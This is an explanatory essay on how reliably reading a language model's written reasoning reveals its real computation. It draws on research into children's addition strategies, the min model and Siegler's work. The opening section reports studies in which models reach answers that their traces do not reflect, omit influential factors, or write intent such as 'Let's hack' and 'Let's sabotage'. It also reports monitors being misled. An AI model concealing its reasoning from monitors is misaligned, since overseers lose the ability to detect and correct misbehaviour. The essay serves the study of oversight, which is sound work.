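# Competing internal strategies and the reliability of monitoring a model's reasoning

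## What monitoring a model's reasoning assumes

A language model can write out equally clear working for two sums but rely on it for only one. Suppose the sums are 367 + 485 and 25 + 75. For the first, the model writes that 7 and 5 make 12, puts down 2, carries 1, continues through the tens and hundreds, and arrives at 852. For the second, it writes that 5 and 5 make 10, carries 1, adds 2, 7 and 1, and arrives at 100. Both answers are right, and the working looks equally sound. But suppose the model got 852 by following the steps it wrote, whereas it recalled 100 and wrote steps to fit. If someone changed the 12 to 13 and let the model continue from there, it would end at 853. A similar change to the working for 25 + 75 would not affect the model's answer.

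AI developers now read a model's written working to catch errors and misbehaviour. How much they can learn from it depends on how often, and on which questions, the model recalls an answer while appearing to calculate it.

### The chain of thought and its readers

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes as reasoning before its answer. People first obtained these texts by prompting models to think step by step. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to reason at length before answering or acting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why this training matters for safety. The training typically rewards the final answer and leaves the reasoning ungraded, so the reasoning may contain things the model has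 learned in training to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave.

Monitoring means having a person or another model read reasoning traces to find errors or misbehaviour. The reader is usually another model, which flags suspicious cases so that the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate further. Sometimes the evidence is explicit, as in the traces Korbak and colleagues cite that contain phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one frontier agent now typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text.

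### Why long computations pass through the text

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, whose structure gives a reason to expect their written reasoning to matter. A transformer produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on what the layer beneath it has computed, at the current position and at earlier ones, so information moves up the stack and forward along the text. A result from the top can reach the bottom again only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Korbak and colleagues concluded that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must at some point go through the written tokens, which act as working memory. The model can carry out a chain short enough to fit inside the stack without writing any of it down.

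The number of steps that must happen in sequence matters much more here than the total amount of work. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an interpretable intermediate step such as a written token. They borrow the measure from circuit theory, where it is the smallest number of simple operations that must follow one another, however many others run in parallel. Adding up a thousand numbers takes only about ten rounds, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems cannot be shortened in this way.

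For a transformer with L layers, a text of T tokens and internal vectors of D numbers, the depth grows at most in proportion to L(log T + log D), so it rises considerably with more layers but very little with a longer text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 11,662 operations between one token and the next for the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, and 4,490 for the smallest. A recurrent network, which passes its hidden state from token to token, has a bound that grows with the length of the text itself, as (L + T) log D, and much more of its reasoning could therefore go unseen.

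These bounds are upper limits on what a model can compute without writing, so they imply that some tasks require writing, but they imply nothing about a small sum, which needs few dependent steps and which the model may write out anyway. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so, and concede that monitoring that relies on propensity is not generally robust. Even when a model must think out loud, only some of its reasoning is guaranteed to be in the text, and the part a monitor is looking for may be elsewhere.

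The boundary between short and long reasoning also shifts. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models, mostly in step with the number of layers. But models have become better at using the depth they have. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model reasons better without a chain of thought when its base network predicts text better, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) found a strong correlation between text prediction and reasoning without a chain of thought.

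One such change of architecture may already be in use. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything down. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is some reassurance about the limit on how much computation Astra can do before writing, but it doesn't show how much a better-trained model gets done within that limit.

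### Readable, load-bearing, faithful

A strategy is a procedure for getting from a problem to an answer. Strategies differ by their steps, so adding 25 and 75 by carrying is a different strategy from recalling that the sum is 100, even though both give the same answer. In a legible strategy, the steps that produce the answer appear in the written reasoning. A shortcut strategy reaches the answer through recall, a surface cue or a heuristic, without needing the written steps. Calling a strategy a shortcut doesn't imply that it is faulty, since recalling 25 + 75 is faster than working it out and just as accurate.

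A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A written step is load-bearing if changing it would change the answer. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because an answer can depend on every step of a trace and also on something the trace leaves out. Usage varies. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, also require a faithful trace to reason correctly. Under the definition used here, a trace that accurately records faulty reasoning is still faithful.

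Arguments for monitoring tend to conflate three claims: that the trace is readable, that the answer depends on it, and that it reports the computation that took place. Readability is the easiest to establish. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model grade traces from five reasoning models for legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output). Every model scored above 97 per cent on legibility and above 95 per cent on coverage. But they deliberately graded only correct answers to very hard questions, because a trace for an easy question may be a rationalisation of an answer the model reached some other way.

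A model can write readable reasoning that its answer does not depend on, and examples are easy to find. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The model gets the perimeter right, but following its written steps would have given the wrong answer, so the 13 came from somewhere the text does not show.

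Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, produced such cases deliberately. They took correct solutions by Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT to grade-school word problems, altered one step, cut the text off there and had the model continue. Only 3.9 per cent of the continuations followed the altered step to a wrong answer, while 94.5 per cent carried on as if the step had not been altered. The 94.5 per cent figure should be treated with caution, because the split between ignoring an error and correcting it varied greatly with the instructions given to the grading model. The 3.9 per cent figure did not change. The model could still see the question and the earlier steps, so it may have recomputed the altered step, but the test does show that the written step did not determine the answer.

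It is harder to show that a model can depend on a trace that reports its reasoning inaccurately, because the experimenter must first show that the model needed the trace. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, did this with a difficult medical-diagnosis task. They counted a trace as necessary if the model, made to answer without one, had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the same diagnosis. They then compared how often the model diagnosed correctly with and without a given fact about the patient in the prompt. If the rates were 50 and 40 per cent, that fact would have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers given when it was included. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers that needed a trace, and the traces almost never mentioned it. The method gives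 a minimum for a whole set of responses and cannot identify which ones the patient's sex affected.

Bürger and colleagues explain how a model's written reasoning can be necessary for its answer yet omit a factor that affected it. A model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units. It can then take the patient's age into account within a single pass, without mentioning it in writing.

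How much a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning is also hard to measure. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B chains of look-ups among invented words and had it state each intermediate result. When they edited a stated result in the text, the final answer changed to the one the edit implied in 88.2 per cent of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal activations at that step, the answer changed correspondingly in 76.9 per cent of cases. Some of the gap may arise because the model rereads the edited line and uses it, whether or not its original computation had used that line.

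Showing that a trace reports the real computation requires still more evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls for evidence that the model's activations encode what a reasoning step states and that this encoding contributes causally to the output. Few studies meet this standard, and those that do tend to cover a handful of cases.

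### What a monitor needs

A trace is useful to a monitor if it contains enough information to reveal the particular thing the monitor is looking for, such as cheating on a test or a plan to deceive a user. A trace that includes "Let's hack" may do this even if it leaves out most of what went on inside the model. OpenAI takes this narrower view in its system card for Astra, which reports a decrease in how far the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). Bürger and colleagues observe that a trace that left nothing out would amount to a transcript of the whole computation, and ask only that it mention the key factors.

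Faithfulness and monitorability call for different tests. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much a trace helps a reader predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. It measures monitorability by changing something in the input that shifts the answer, then checking whether a monitor that sees only the trace can detect that change's influence.

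Passing one test does not ensure passing the other, as Li and colleagues found when they studied traces in which a model looked for security flaws in code. They located a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to identifying a vulnerability. Removing this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence (p = 0.051) that the stated step influenced the answer. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, and asked it to grade the analysis. The jury's grades were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 53 per cent it would have scored by grading every analysis "correct".

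In one case, the model claimed that null characters embedded in a string would cause a buffer overflow. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which is false because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well over the whole set, so the materials contained usable information. A reader who cannot judge the claims in a trace can misjudge it even when the trace is faithful.

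### One figure for a whole model

Developers and researchers usually assess whether traces are faithful by testing a limited set of inputs and averaging the results. Often they plant a hint in the question and count how many traces mention it. They then treat the average as a fact about the model, which assumes that the model has a single degree of faithfulness that a sample can measure.

Jia and Mu concluded from their experiments that the chain of thought is "not uniformly faithful or unfaithful". If they are right, a score of 60 per cent could come from a model that uses a legible strategy on 60 of 100 questions and a shortcut on the other 40. The score would then describe the model's strategy mix, meaning how often it uses each strategy on a given set of inputs, and could be quite different on another set of questions. Reading the traces more closely might not show which strategy the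 model used on which question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the steps that matter to an answer can be identified from the text reasonably easily when the answer is wrong, but hardly at all when it is right.

Psychologists who studied children's arithmetic faced the same difficulty decades ago. Robert Siegler and others found that one child uses several strategies, that averages hide this, and that a child may use a shortcut before reporting it. Their work is relevant here because they had to find a way to tell which strategy a child had used on each problem when neither the answer nor the child's own account could settle it. Their findings are not evidence about what happens inside a transformer.

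## How children keep and choose among several ways of adding

Six- and seven-year-olds use several strategies to add small numbers, but by the 1980s psychologists widely accepted the min model, which claims that children of this age always use the min strategy. To add 3 and 6 with this strategy, a child starts at the larger number and counts up by the smaller one: 6, 7, 8, 9. The strategy is named after the minimum of the two numbers, which determines how much the child has to count. For fifteen years, almost every test supported the min model, because the tests relied on average solution times and a mixture of strategies can produce the same averages as a single one.

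### Why solution times seemed to confirm the min model

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, showed thirty first graders every two-number addition problem with a sum of five or less. The children answered by pressing one of six buttons. They made too few errors to analyze, so Suppes and Groen looked at how long the correct answers took.

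They imagined the child using a mental counter, which can jump to a starting number in one move and then goes up by one at a time. If the jump takes α seconds and each step up takes β seconds, a sum that needs x steps takes

T = α + βx.

A child could use such a counter in five ways. The child could start at zero and count out both numbers. In the other four ways, the child starts at the first number, the second, the smaller or the larger, and counts on by the other one. The number of steps, x, depends on the method. For 1 + 4, the five ways take 5, 4, 1, 4 and 1 steps, in that order.

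Suppes and Groen fitted α and β for each way of counting and compared the predicted times with the children's average times. Starting at the larger number fitted best. A sum that needed no counting took about 3.3 seconds, and each counting step added about 0.7 seconds. The children's teachers do not seem to have taught them to start at the larger number.

Suppes and Groen drew only a modest conclusion, because in sums this small the smaller number is never more than 2, and the children might just have had special ways of dealing with 0 and 1. A child who looked answers up in a memorised table could also produce exactly the same times, given suitable assumptions about how long the lookup takes. The equation also relied on the assumption that every child used the same method, which Suppes and Groen noted might be false.

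Later results made these doubts easy to forget. In 1972 Groen and Parkman extended the test to sums as large as 5 + 4. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) recount in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* that the smaller number again best predicted first graders' times, and that each step took about 410 milliseconds. The exceptions were doubles such as 3 + 3, which children answered quickly whatever their size, so Groen and Parkman concluded that children recalled those answers.

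Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but by only 20 milliseconds a step, which is implausibly fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually recall the answer and count only when recall fails, on about 5 per cent of trials. Counting at the children's rate of 410 milliseconds a step on 5 per cent of trials would add about 20 milliseconds a step to the average. Groen and Parkman explained the adults' slope as an average over two strategies, but they interpreted the children's slope as the speed of a single strategy.

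### Several strategies behind one average

To check this assumption, Siegler timed young children's answers to simple sums and asked them how they had reached each one, in a study published in 1987 as *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*. Averaged over all trials, the times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as in earlier studies. But the children's explanations were evidence against the min model. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, reports that the children described five approaches and said they had used the min strategy on only 36 per cent of trials. Most children described at least three approaches, so the variety did not come from pooling children who each used only one method.

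Siegler then sorted the times by the strategy the child had reported. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86 per cent of the variance in solution times, so the size of the smaller number accounted for most of the difference between quick and slow answers. This was a better fit than in any earlier study or in Siegler's own data before sorting. On trials where children reported another strategy, the model always explained less than 40 per cent.

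Sorting the trials by the strategy children reported also tested whether the reports were accurate. The min model fitted one group of trials very well and the rest poorly. If the children had been making up their explanations, each group would have contained much the same mix of strategies, and the model would have fitted them all about equally well. The reports must therefore have been right much of the time, though children do sometimes describe a strategy other than the one they used.

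A mixture of strategies can look like the min strategy. Suppose a child adds only by recall, which takes 2 seconds, or by counting from one, which takes 7 seconds for any sum that comes to nine. The child usually recalls 8 + 1 but rarely recalls 5 + 4.

| Problem | Share recalled (2 s) | Share counted from one (7 s) | Average time | Min model: 2 s plus 1 s per count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 1 | 80% | 20% | 3 s | 3 s |
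| 7 + 2 | 60% | 40% | 4 s | 4 s |
| 6 + 3 | 40% | 60% | 5 s | 5 s |
| 5 + 4 | 20% | 80% | 6 s | 6 s |

This child took 2 seconds to recall an answer and 7 seconds to count one out, whatever the smaller number was. The average time rises because the child recalls the later sums less often and has to count instead. A psychologist who had only the averages, and not the separate times for recall and counting, would conclude that the child counts up from the larger number at one count a second, which the child never does.

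In Siegler's data, children counted up from the larger number on about a third of trials, so the min model was partly right. But nobody could have worked out that share from the averaged line, even with more data of the same kind. By 1988 researchers had found the line in groups and in individual children, in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special education, and each replication had made them more confident in the wrong explanation.

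*Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education* (Siegler, 2003) describes interviews with teachers of the first three grades. All of them knew that their pupils used several strategies, and most thought this was bad. One said she was constantly telling pupils not to count on their fingers. Asked how often she had told the child who did it most, she replied, "How many days have there been in the school year so far?" Pupils who were told to stop kept counting on their fingers with their hands in their laps or behind their backs.

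### Watching a strategy appear

Sorting trials by strategy shows which strategies a child has at one time, but not how the child acquires a new one. Tests several months apart don't show this either, because the change happens between them. In the microgenetic method, researchers observe learners closely while their way of solving problems is changing. Siegler and Kevin Crowley set out its requirements in *The microgenetic method* (1991). Researchers must observe individual children throughout the period of change, observe them frequently relative to the speed of the change, and analyse each trial to infer what produced the change.

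Siegler and Eric Jenkins, a graduate student, had by then used the method to watch children discover the min strategy, which is counting up from the larger number. They selected four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing it and gave each child seven sums a day for about thirty sessions. After each sum they asked the child how he or she had solved it and checked the explanation against a video recording. This let them identify the exact trial on which a child first used the strategy.

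Siegler reported in 1988, while the study was still under way, that seven of the nine children had discovered the strategy. Some found it within five sessions and others only after the twenty-fifth. Some were aware that they had found a new and better way to add.

During the study, Siegler and Jenkins introduced sums that paired a large number with a very small one, such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23. These are very hard for a child who counts from one, but a child who uses the min strategy, starting at the larger number, has to count only two or three steps. Within two sessions, the children's use of the min strategy rose from 15 to 65 per cent of the trials on which they counted. It stayed high when the experimenters went back to ordinary sums such as 7 + 4. Some of the rise came from children who discovered the strategy when the new sums appeared, and some from children who already knew it but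 had rarely used it until the problems changed.

Children can discover a better way of adding even when their old method still works. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, cite the finished study by Siegler and Jenkins, in which 71 per cent of the discoveries came on easy sums. With seven discoverers, that would mean five children. In Grupe and Bray's own study, 27 kindergartners solved twelve sums twice a week for twelve weeks. They discovered the min strategy equally often on small sums, on larger ones and on challenge problems like 24 + 3. However, each session contained six small sums and only three of each harder kind, so children were twice as likely to discover the strategy on any given harder sum as on a small one. Hard problems therefore seem to help.

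These samples are small because each child has to be observed so closely. Constant questioning might also change how a child solves the next problem. However, Siegler (2006) reports in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* that explanations collected immediately after each problem have proved valid with children as young as five, and that asking for them has not changed the children's behaviour.

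### Overlapping waves

Siegler proposed that children's arithmetic develops in overlapping waves, with several strategies coexisting at any time and their shares rising and falling gradually. As a child gained experience, counting from one would start high and decline, the min strategy would rise and then fall, and recall would climb slowly throughout. Psychologists had often described this development as a series of steps, in which a child first counts from one, moves to the min strategy during first grade, and recalls answers by third or fourth grade.

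This account implies that children will keep using poor strategies after finding better ones, and they do, sometimes for years. A child given the same sum on different occasions may count from one, count up from the larger number or recall the answer. Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports Siegler's summary of about fifty microgenetic studies, in which children who had discovered a more effective strategy often went back to an older one for a while.

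The variety persists as children get older. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third and fifth graders used nine strategies between them for sums such as 34 + 68, and that individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders did. Adults also use more than one strategy. In a 1996 study by LeFevre and colleagues, summarised by Barrouillet and Thevenot, adults said they had recalled the answers to more than 80 per cent of small sums but only 47 per cent of larger ones, excluding doubles.

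*Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) tested the overlapping waves model statistically, which bears on the objection that each child really has one strategy at a time and the rest is measurement error. The study recorded the strategies and accuracy of 98 children learning single-digit multiplication once a week for eight weeks. It used latent growth modelling, which estimates how an unobserved quantity changes in each child from repeated observations of what the child does. Here the quantity is roughly the maturity of the child's methods, and it sets the probability of each strategy, so a child in the middle of the scale should use several. The results supported the model. Children whose strategies matured faster also improved more in accuracy, and those with better working memory did better on both measures.

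De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, later applied the same kind of model to a different skill. They showed 66 eleven-year-olds chains of interlocking gears and asked which way the last gear would turn. Some children traced the motion from gear to gear with a finger or their eyes, some labelled the gears left and right in turn, and a few checked whether the number of gears was odd or even. The strategies fell into the expected order, from tracing to the odd-or-even rule, but individual children sometimes moved backwards or skipped a strategy. The model requires the researcher to rank the strategies from less to more mature, so it would be less useful for a skill in which no strategy is clearly more advanced than another.

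### How the choice model works

A child who knows several ways to add might choose one for each sum by looking at the problem and comparing the options. Siegler and colleagues wrote a computer simulation to see whether a simpler process could explain the choice. The version Siegler described in 1988 has the three strategies young children use most: recall (which psychologists call retrieval), the min strategy and counting from one.

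The simulation associates each problem with right and wrong answers, so 5 + 3 is linked to 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8. The distribution of associative strength is peaked when nearly all of it belongs to the correct answer and flat when several answers share it. The simulation also records how fast and how accurate each strategy has been, both on the problem at hand and across all problems, and combines the two records into a single strength for that strategy. When a problem is new, it uses only the record across all problems.

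To answer a sum, the simulation picks a strategy at random, with odds proportional to each strategy's strength. If it picks a counting strategy, it carries out the count and states the result. If it picks recall, it draws an answer at random from those associated with the problem, with odds proportional to the strength of each association. It states that answer if the association's strength exceeds a threshold called the confidence criterion. Otherwise, it discards the answer and picks a strategy again, repeating the process until it states an answer.

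In an invented example, the strategies for 3 + 5 have strengths of 5 for recall, 3 for the min strategy and 2 for counting from one. The simulation picks strategies in proportion to their strengths, so it picks recall 50 per cent of the time, the min strategy 30 per cent and counting from one 20 per cent. The problem's associations with possible answers have strengths of 0.35 for 8, 0.25 for 7 and 0.20 for 9, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other answers. The criterion for stating a recalled answer is 0.30, so only 8 is strong enough to state. On its first pick, the simulation states a recalled answer with probability 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. With probability 0.325, it recalls an answer too weak to state and has to pick again with the same odds. Dividing by the 0.675 of picks that produce an answer gives final shares of 26 per cent for recall, 44 per cent for the min strategy and 30 per cent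 for counting from one.

In Siegler's illustration, the link between 2 + 1 and 3 has a strength of 0.80. If the strategy strengths and the criterion stay the same, recall supplies 44 per cent of the answers. The simulation is no more likely to try recall on this problem, but recall more often produces an answer strong enough to state, so the simulation falls back on counting less often.

The confidence criterion can also explain differences between children who know the same amount. If the criterion in the example rises to 0.40, the simulation will never state a recalled answer to 3 + 5, but it will recall 2 + 1 as often as before. Some first graders, whom Siegler calls perfectionists, behave like this. They were as accurate as the good students and scored as well on achievement tests, but they relied on memory only for the easiest sums and counted for the rest. A child's mix of strategies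 is therefore a poor guide to what the child knows, because it also depends on how sure the child needs to be before stating a recalled answer.

### Why 9 + 1 and 5 + 5 draw different strategies

Kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they are more likely to count from one. The simulation learned to do the same from its results. Each time it produces an answer, it strengthens the link between that answer and the problem and updates the record of the strategy it used.

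The min strategy takes one count on 9 + 1 and five on 5 + 5, while counting from one takes ten on either problem. The min strategy would therefore be better on both if every count were equally hard. But young children are slower and make more mistakes on each count when they start from a number other than one. Suppose each count takes half a second when a child starts from one and 1.2 seconds otherwise. The min strategy then takes 1.2 seconds on 9 + 1 and 6 seconds on 5 + 5, while counting from one takes 5 seconds on either. These times are invented, but the simulation had a similar difference in speed and error rate built in, and it learned from experience that counting from one worked better on 5 + 5.

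The same process gradually moves the simulation from counting to recall. Each correct count strengthens the link between the problem and the right answer, until the simulation can recall that answer, which is faster than any way of counting. The simulation therefore stops counting sooner when it counts more accurately. Counting errors also have lasting effects, because a wrong answer strengthens its own link to the problem. A child who works out 8 × 4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36. Children who recall the answer and adults under time pressure tend to make the same kinds of mistake.

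Early mistakes need not be permanent. In a version of the simulation for multiplication, eight of the first ten answers to 8 × 9 were wrong. But 72 came up more often than any other answer, so its link to the problem grew strongest. By the end of the learning phase, the simulation was right 99 per cent of the time.

The simulation's choices fit the problems because it keeps a record of which strategies worked. It does not analyze a problem to work out which strategy would suit it, and Siegler stresses that no explicit process of self-management produces the learning. If children choose in this way, sensible choices are not evidence of deliberation, and a child may have no reason to give for using one strategy rather than another.

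The simulation reproduces many of the patterns in children's choices. Like children, it recalls answers mostly when both numbers are small, uses the min strategy mostly when one number is very small and the other much larger, and counts from one mostly when both are large. A textbook figure from Macmillan, based on Siegler's data, shows a related pattern in four- and five-year-olds, who usually recalled the answer to 2 + 2 but used a visible strategy such as counting for 4 + 3. The match between the simulation and children shows that a process without an overseer could produce these patterns. It doesn't rule out deliberation in children, who from about second grade also adjust their strategies to time limits and instructions.

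Researchers also dispute whether people recall the answers to the easiest sums. Barrouillet and Thevenot timed 91 adults on sums of numbers from 1 to 4, whose answers nearly everyone had assumed adults recall. The times rose steadily with the size of both numbers, from 590 milliseconds for 1 + 1 to 768 for 2 + 4, although doubles were faster than other sums. They argue that adults run through part of the number sequence too fast to notice. Chen and Campbell (2018) reply that the published times contradict the counting account's predictions in several places, and that an established model of recall predicts the important results just as well. Both sides rely on response times, although Suppes and Groen had warned fifty years earlier that counting and table look-up could produce identical times. If Barrouillet and Thevenot are right, some trials that researchers have classed as recall were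 very fast counts.

### How the models came to discover strategies

The 1988 simulation could choose among the strategies it had but could not invent new ones, and neither could its successor, ASCM (Siegler and Shipley, 1995). In *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, Crowley, Shrager and Siegler (1997) argued that neither association nor metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) could alone account for children's discoveries, and proposed that the two compete.

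Shrager and Siegler simulated this idea in *SCADS* (1998), which added three components to ASCM. As Siegler explains them, an "attentional spotlight" gives extra resources to any strategy the system has not yet mastered. Once a strategy becomes automatic, it needs less attention, and the freed resources go to looking for improvements. SCADS examines the steps it has just carried out and applies two rules. It deletes redundant steps, and if a strategy succeeds more often when its steps come in a certain order, it creates a version that always uses that order. These rules can turn counting from one into the min strategy, because a child doesn't need to count out the larger number and does better by always starting with it.

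The rules can also produce invalid strategies, such as one that counts the first number twice. Before SCADS tries a proposed strategy, a "goal sketch filter" rejects it unless it represents both numbers and includes both in the total. Shrager and Siegler included the filter because the preschoolers in the study with Jenkins had found a variety of valid strategies but no invalid ones over thirty sessions.

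SCADS matches children's addition in at least eight ways. For example, it discovers the same strategies as children, in the same order, without trial and error and without having to fail first. The modellers deliberately included only the mechanisms needed to reproduce the known findings, so the match shows only that a fairly simple system can behave as the children did. It would take new predictions to show that children work the same way. Siegler and Araya later extended SCADS to problems on which children use a shortcut before they report it, and other researchers have built a neural-network version of the choice model.

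The filter and the search for improvements are a kind of oversight, so the claim that children need no overseer applies to choosing among strategies they already have, but not to inventing new ones.

### Comparing strategies fairly

According to the choice model, children tend to use each strategy on the problems where it works best for them. To test this, a researcher has to know how well each strategy works on each problem, but the children's own choices distort the evidence.

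Suppose a child faces ten easy sums and ten hard ones. She recalls the answers to the easy sums and gets all ten right, then counts for the hard ones and gets eight right. Recall appears more accurate than counting, at 100 per cent against 80, but only because she used it on the easy sums. If she had to recall the hard sums too, she might get only four right, and if she had to count for the easy ones, she might get all ten. Recall would then score 70 per cent on all twenty sums, and counting 90.

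Siegler and Lemaire (1997) introduced the choice/no-choice method in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication* to get round this problem. As Luwel and Verschaffel describe it, each participant is tested under two types of condition. In the choice condition, people solve each problem however they like. In each no-choice condition, they must use one specified strategy on every problem, and there is a separate condition for each strategy. Researchers can then measure the speed and accuracy of a strategy regardless of which problems a person would have chosen to use it on. They can also check whether people in the choice condition tended to choose the strategy that worked better for them on each problem. Siegler and Lemaire used the method in three multiplication experiments to test the predictions of ASCM.

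*Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* reviews about ten years of studies that used the method. It is hard to apply when there are many strategies, because each one needs its own round of forced trials. Lemaire and Brun's nine strategies for two-digit addition would need nine such rounds, as well as the free one. Researchers can allow only two or three strategies, but then the choice condition no longer shows what people would do if left alone.

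It is also hard to make people use a particular mental strategy. An adult told to solve 2 + 2 by counting up from 2 may still think of 4, and a child who has never memorised the answer to 17 + 8 cannot recall it on request. The experimenter therefore needs independent evidence that people followed the instruction, such as visible counting or a characteristic pattern of solution times. Even people who comply may perform differently from usual, because they no longer have to select a strategy or switch between strategies. The fastest strategy for a problem is not always the most accurate, so the data alone may not show which choice was best.

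A further problem is that free choices depend on more than the sum in front of the person. In *Strategy Repetition in Young and Older Adults*, Lemaire and Leclere asked people to estimate products such as 47 × 86 by rounding both numbers down, to 40 × 80, or both up, to 50 × 90. Participants were supposed to choose the better strategy each time, but both age groups repeated their previous strategy more often than chance would predict. Someone who rounds down on 47 × 86 may do so partly because rounding down was right for the previous problem, and might have rounded up if the problems had come in a different order.

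## When a strategy is used but not reported

Sorting trials by strategy, as Siegler did with children's addition, works only if the children's explanations are right most of the time. But a child who has just found a faster method may describe the old one for several trials in a row. Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998) observed this in German second graders, in *A Microgenetic Analysis of Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*. They used problems for which they could usually tell from the solution time whether a child had enough time to do the calculation.

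### Problems with a way round the arithmetic

A child can solve 18 + 16 − 16 by adding 16 to 18 and then subtracting 16 from 34. Adding and subtracting the same number changes nothing, so the child can also skip the arithmetic and say 18. Psychologists call problems of this form, A + B − B, inversion problems. The shortcut doesn't work on standard problems, which have the form A + B − C.

Siegler and Roberto Araya review the earlier research in a chapter of *Advances in Child Development and Behavior* (Kail, 2005). In 1990 Bisanz and LeFevre gave children inversion problems (A + B − B) with different values of B. Larger values slow down children who calculate but not those who use the shortcut. By this test, only about 40 per cent of children between first and fourth grade relied on the shortcut. Some of the others used negation, a halfway method in which they typically counted up to A +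 B on their fingers, then put all the fingers down at once and said A.

Comparing times for large and small B reveals a child's usual method but not the method behind any one answer. Siegler and Stern could classify single answers because the two methods differ so much in speed. In their study, 92 per cent of solution times were either 4 seconds or less or 8 seconds or more, with about as many in one group as in the other. They also videotaped the children and asked them, straight after each problem, how they had solved it. This gave them two sources of evidence on every trial, and the two could disagree. Siegler describes five resulting categories:

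| Category | Solution time | What the child did and said |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 8 seconds or more | Behaviour and explanation both indicated adding and subtracting all three numbers |
| Negation | No set limit | Added the first two numbers, then answered without subtracting the third |
| Shortcut | 4 seconds or less | No visible calculation; said they had not added or subtracted |
| Unconscious shortcut | 4 seconds or less | No visible calculation; said they had calculated |
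| Computation/shortcut | More than 4 seconds | Said they had used the shortcut |

Siegler and Araya set the lower limit for computation at 4 seconds instead of 8, which makes little difference because so few times fell between the two. They explain that "unconscious" means only that the child did not put the strategy into words. A trial counts as unconscious if the child used a shortcut strategy but reported a different one.

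In the first session, Siegler and Stern gave 39 children ten inversion problems and ten standard ones. They excluded the eight children who used the shortcut and randomly assigned the other 31 to two groups for seven more weekly sessions. In sessions 2, 3, 4 and 6, the blocked group received twenty inversion problems, while the mixed group received ten inversion problems and ten standard ones. Both groups received the same even mixture in sessions 5 and 7. The last session included new problems that looked similar. The shortcut solves some of these (A − B + B) but not others (A + B + B).

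Siegler and Stern used the two groups to test a hypothesis about activation, meaning how readily a strategy comes into play. They proposed that activation rises with practice, and that a child needs less of it to use a strategy than to report it. If so, children should use the shortcut before they report it, and the blocked group, who could use it on every problem, should start doing both sooner than the other group.

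### The shortcut before the report

Siegler and Stern found that almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut before they first reported it. In the blocked group, 80 per cent reported it within five trials of their first answer that was too fast to have been calculated.

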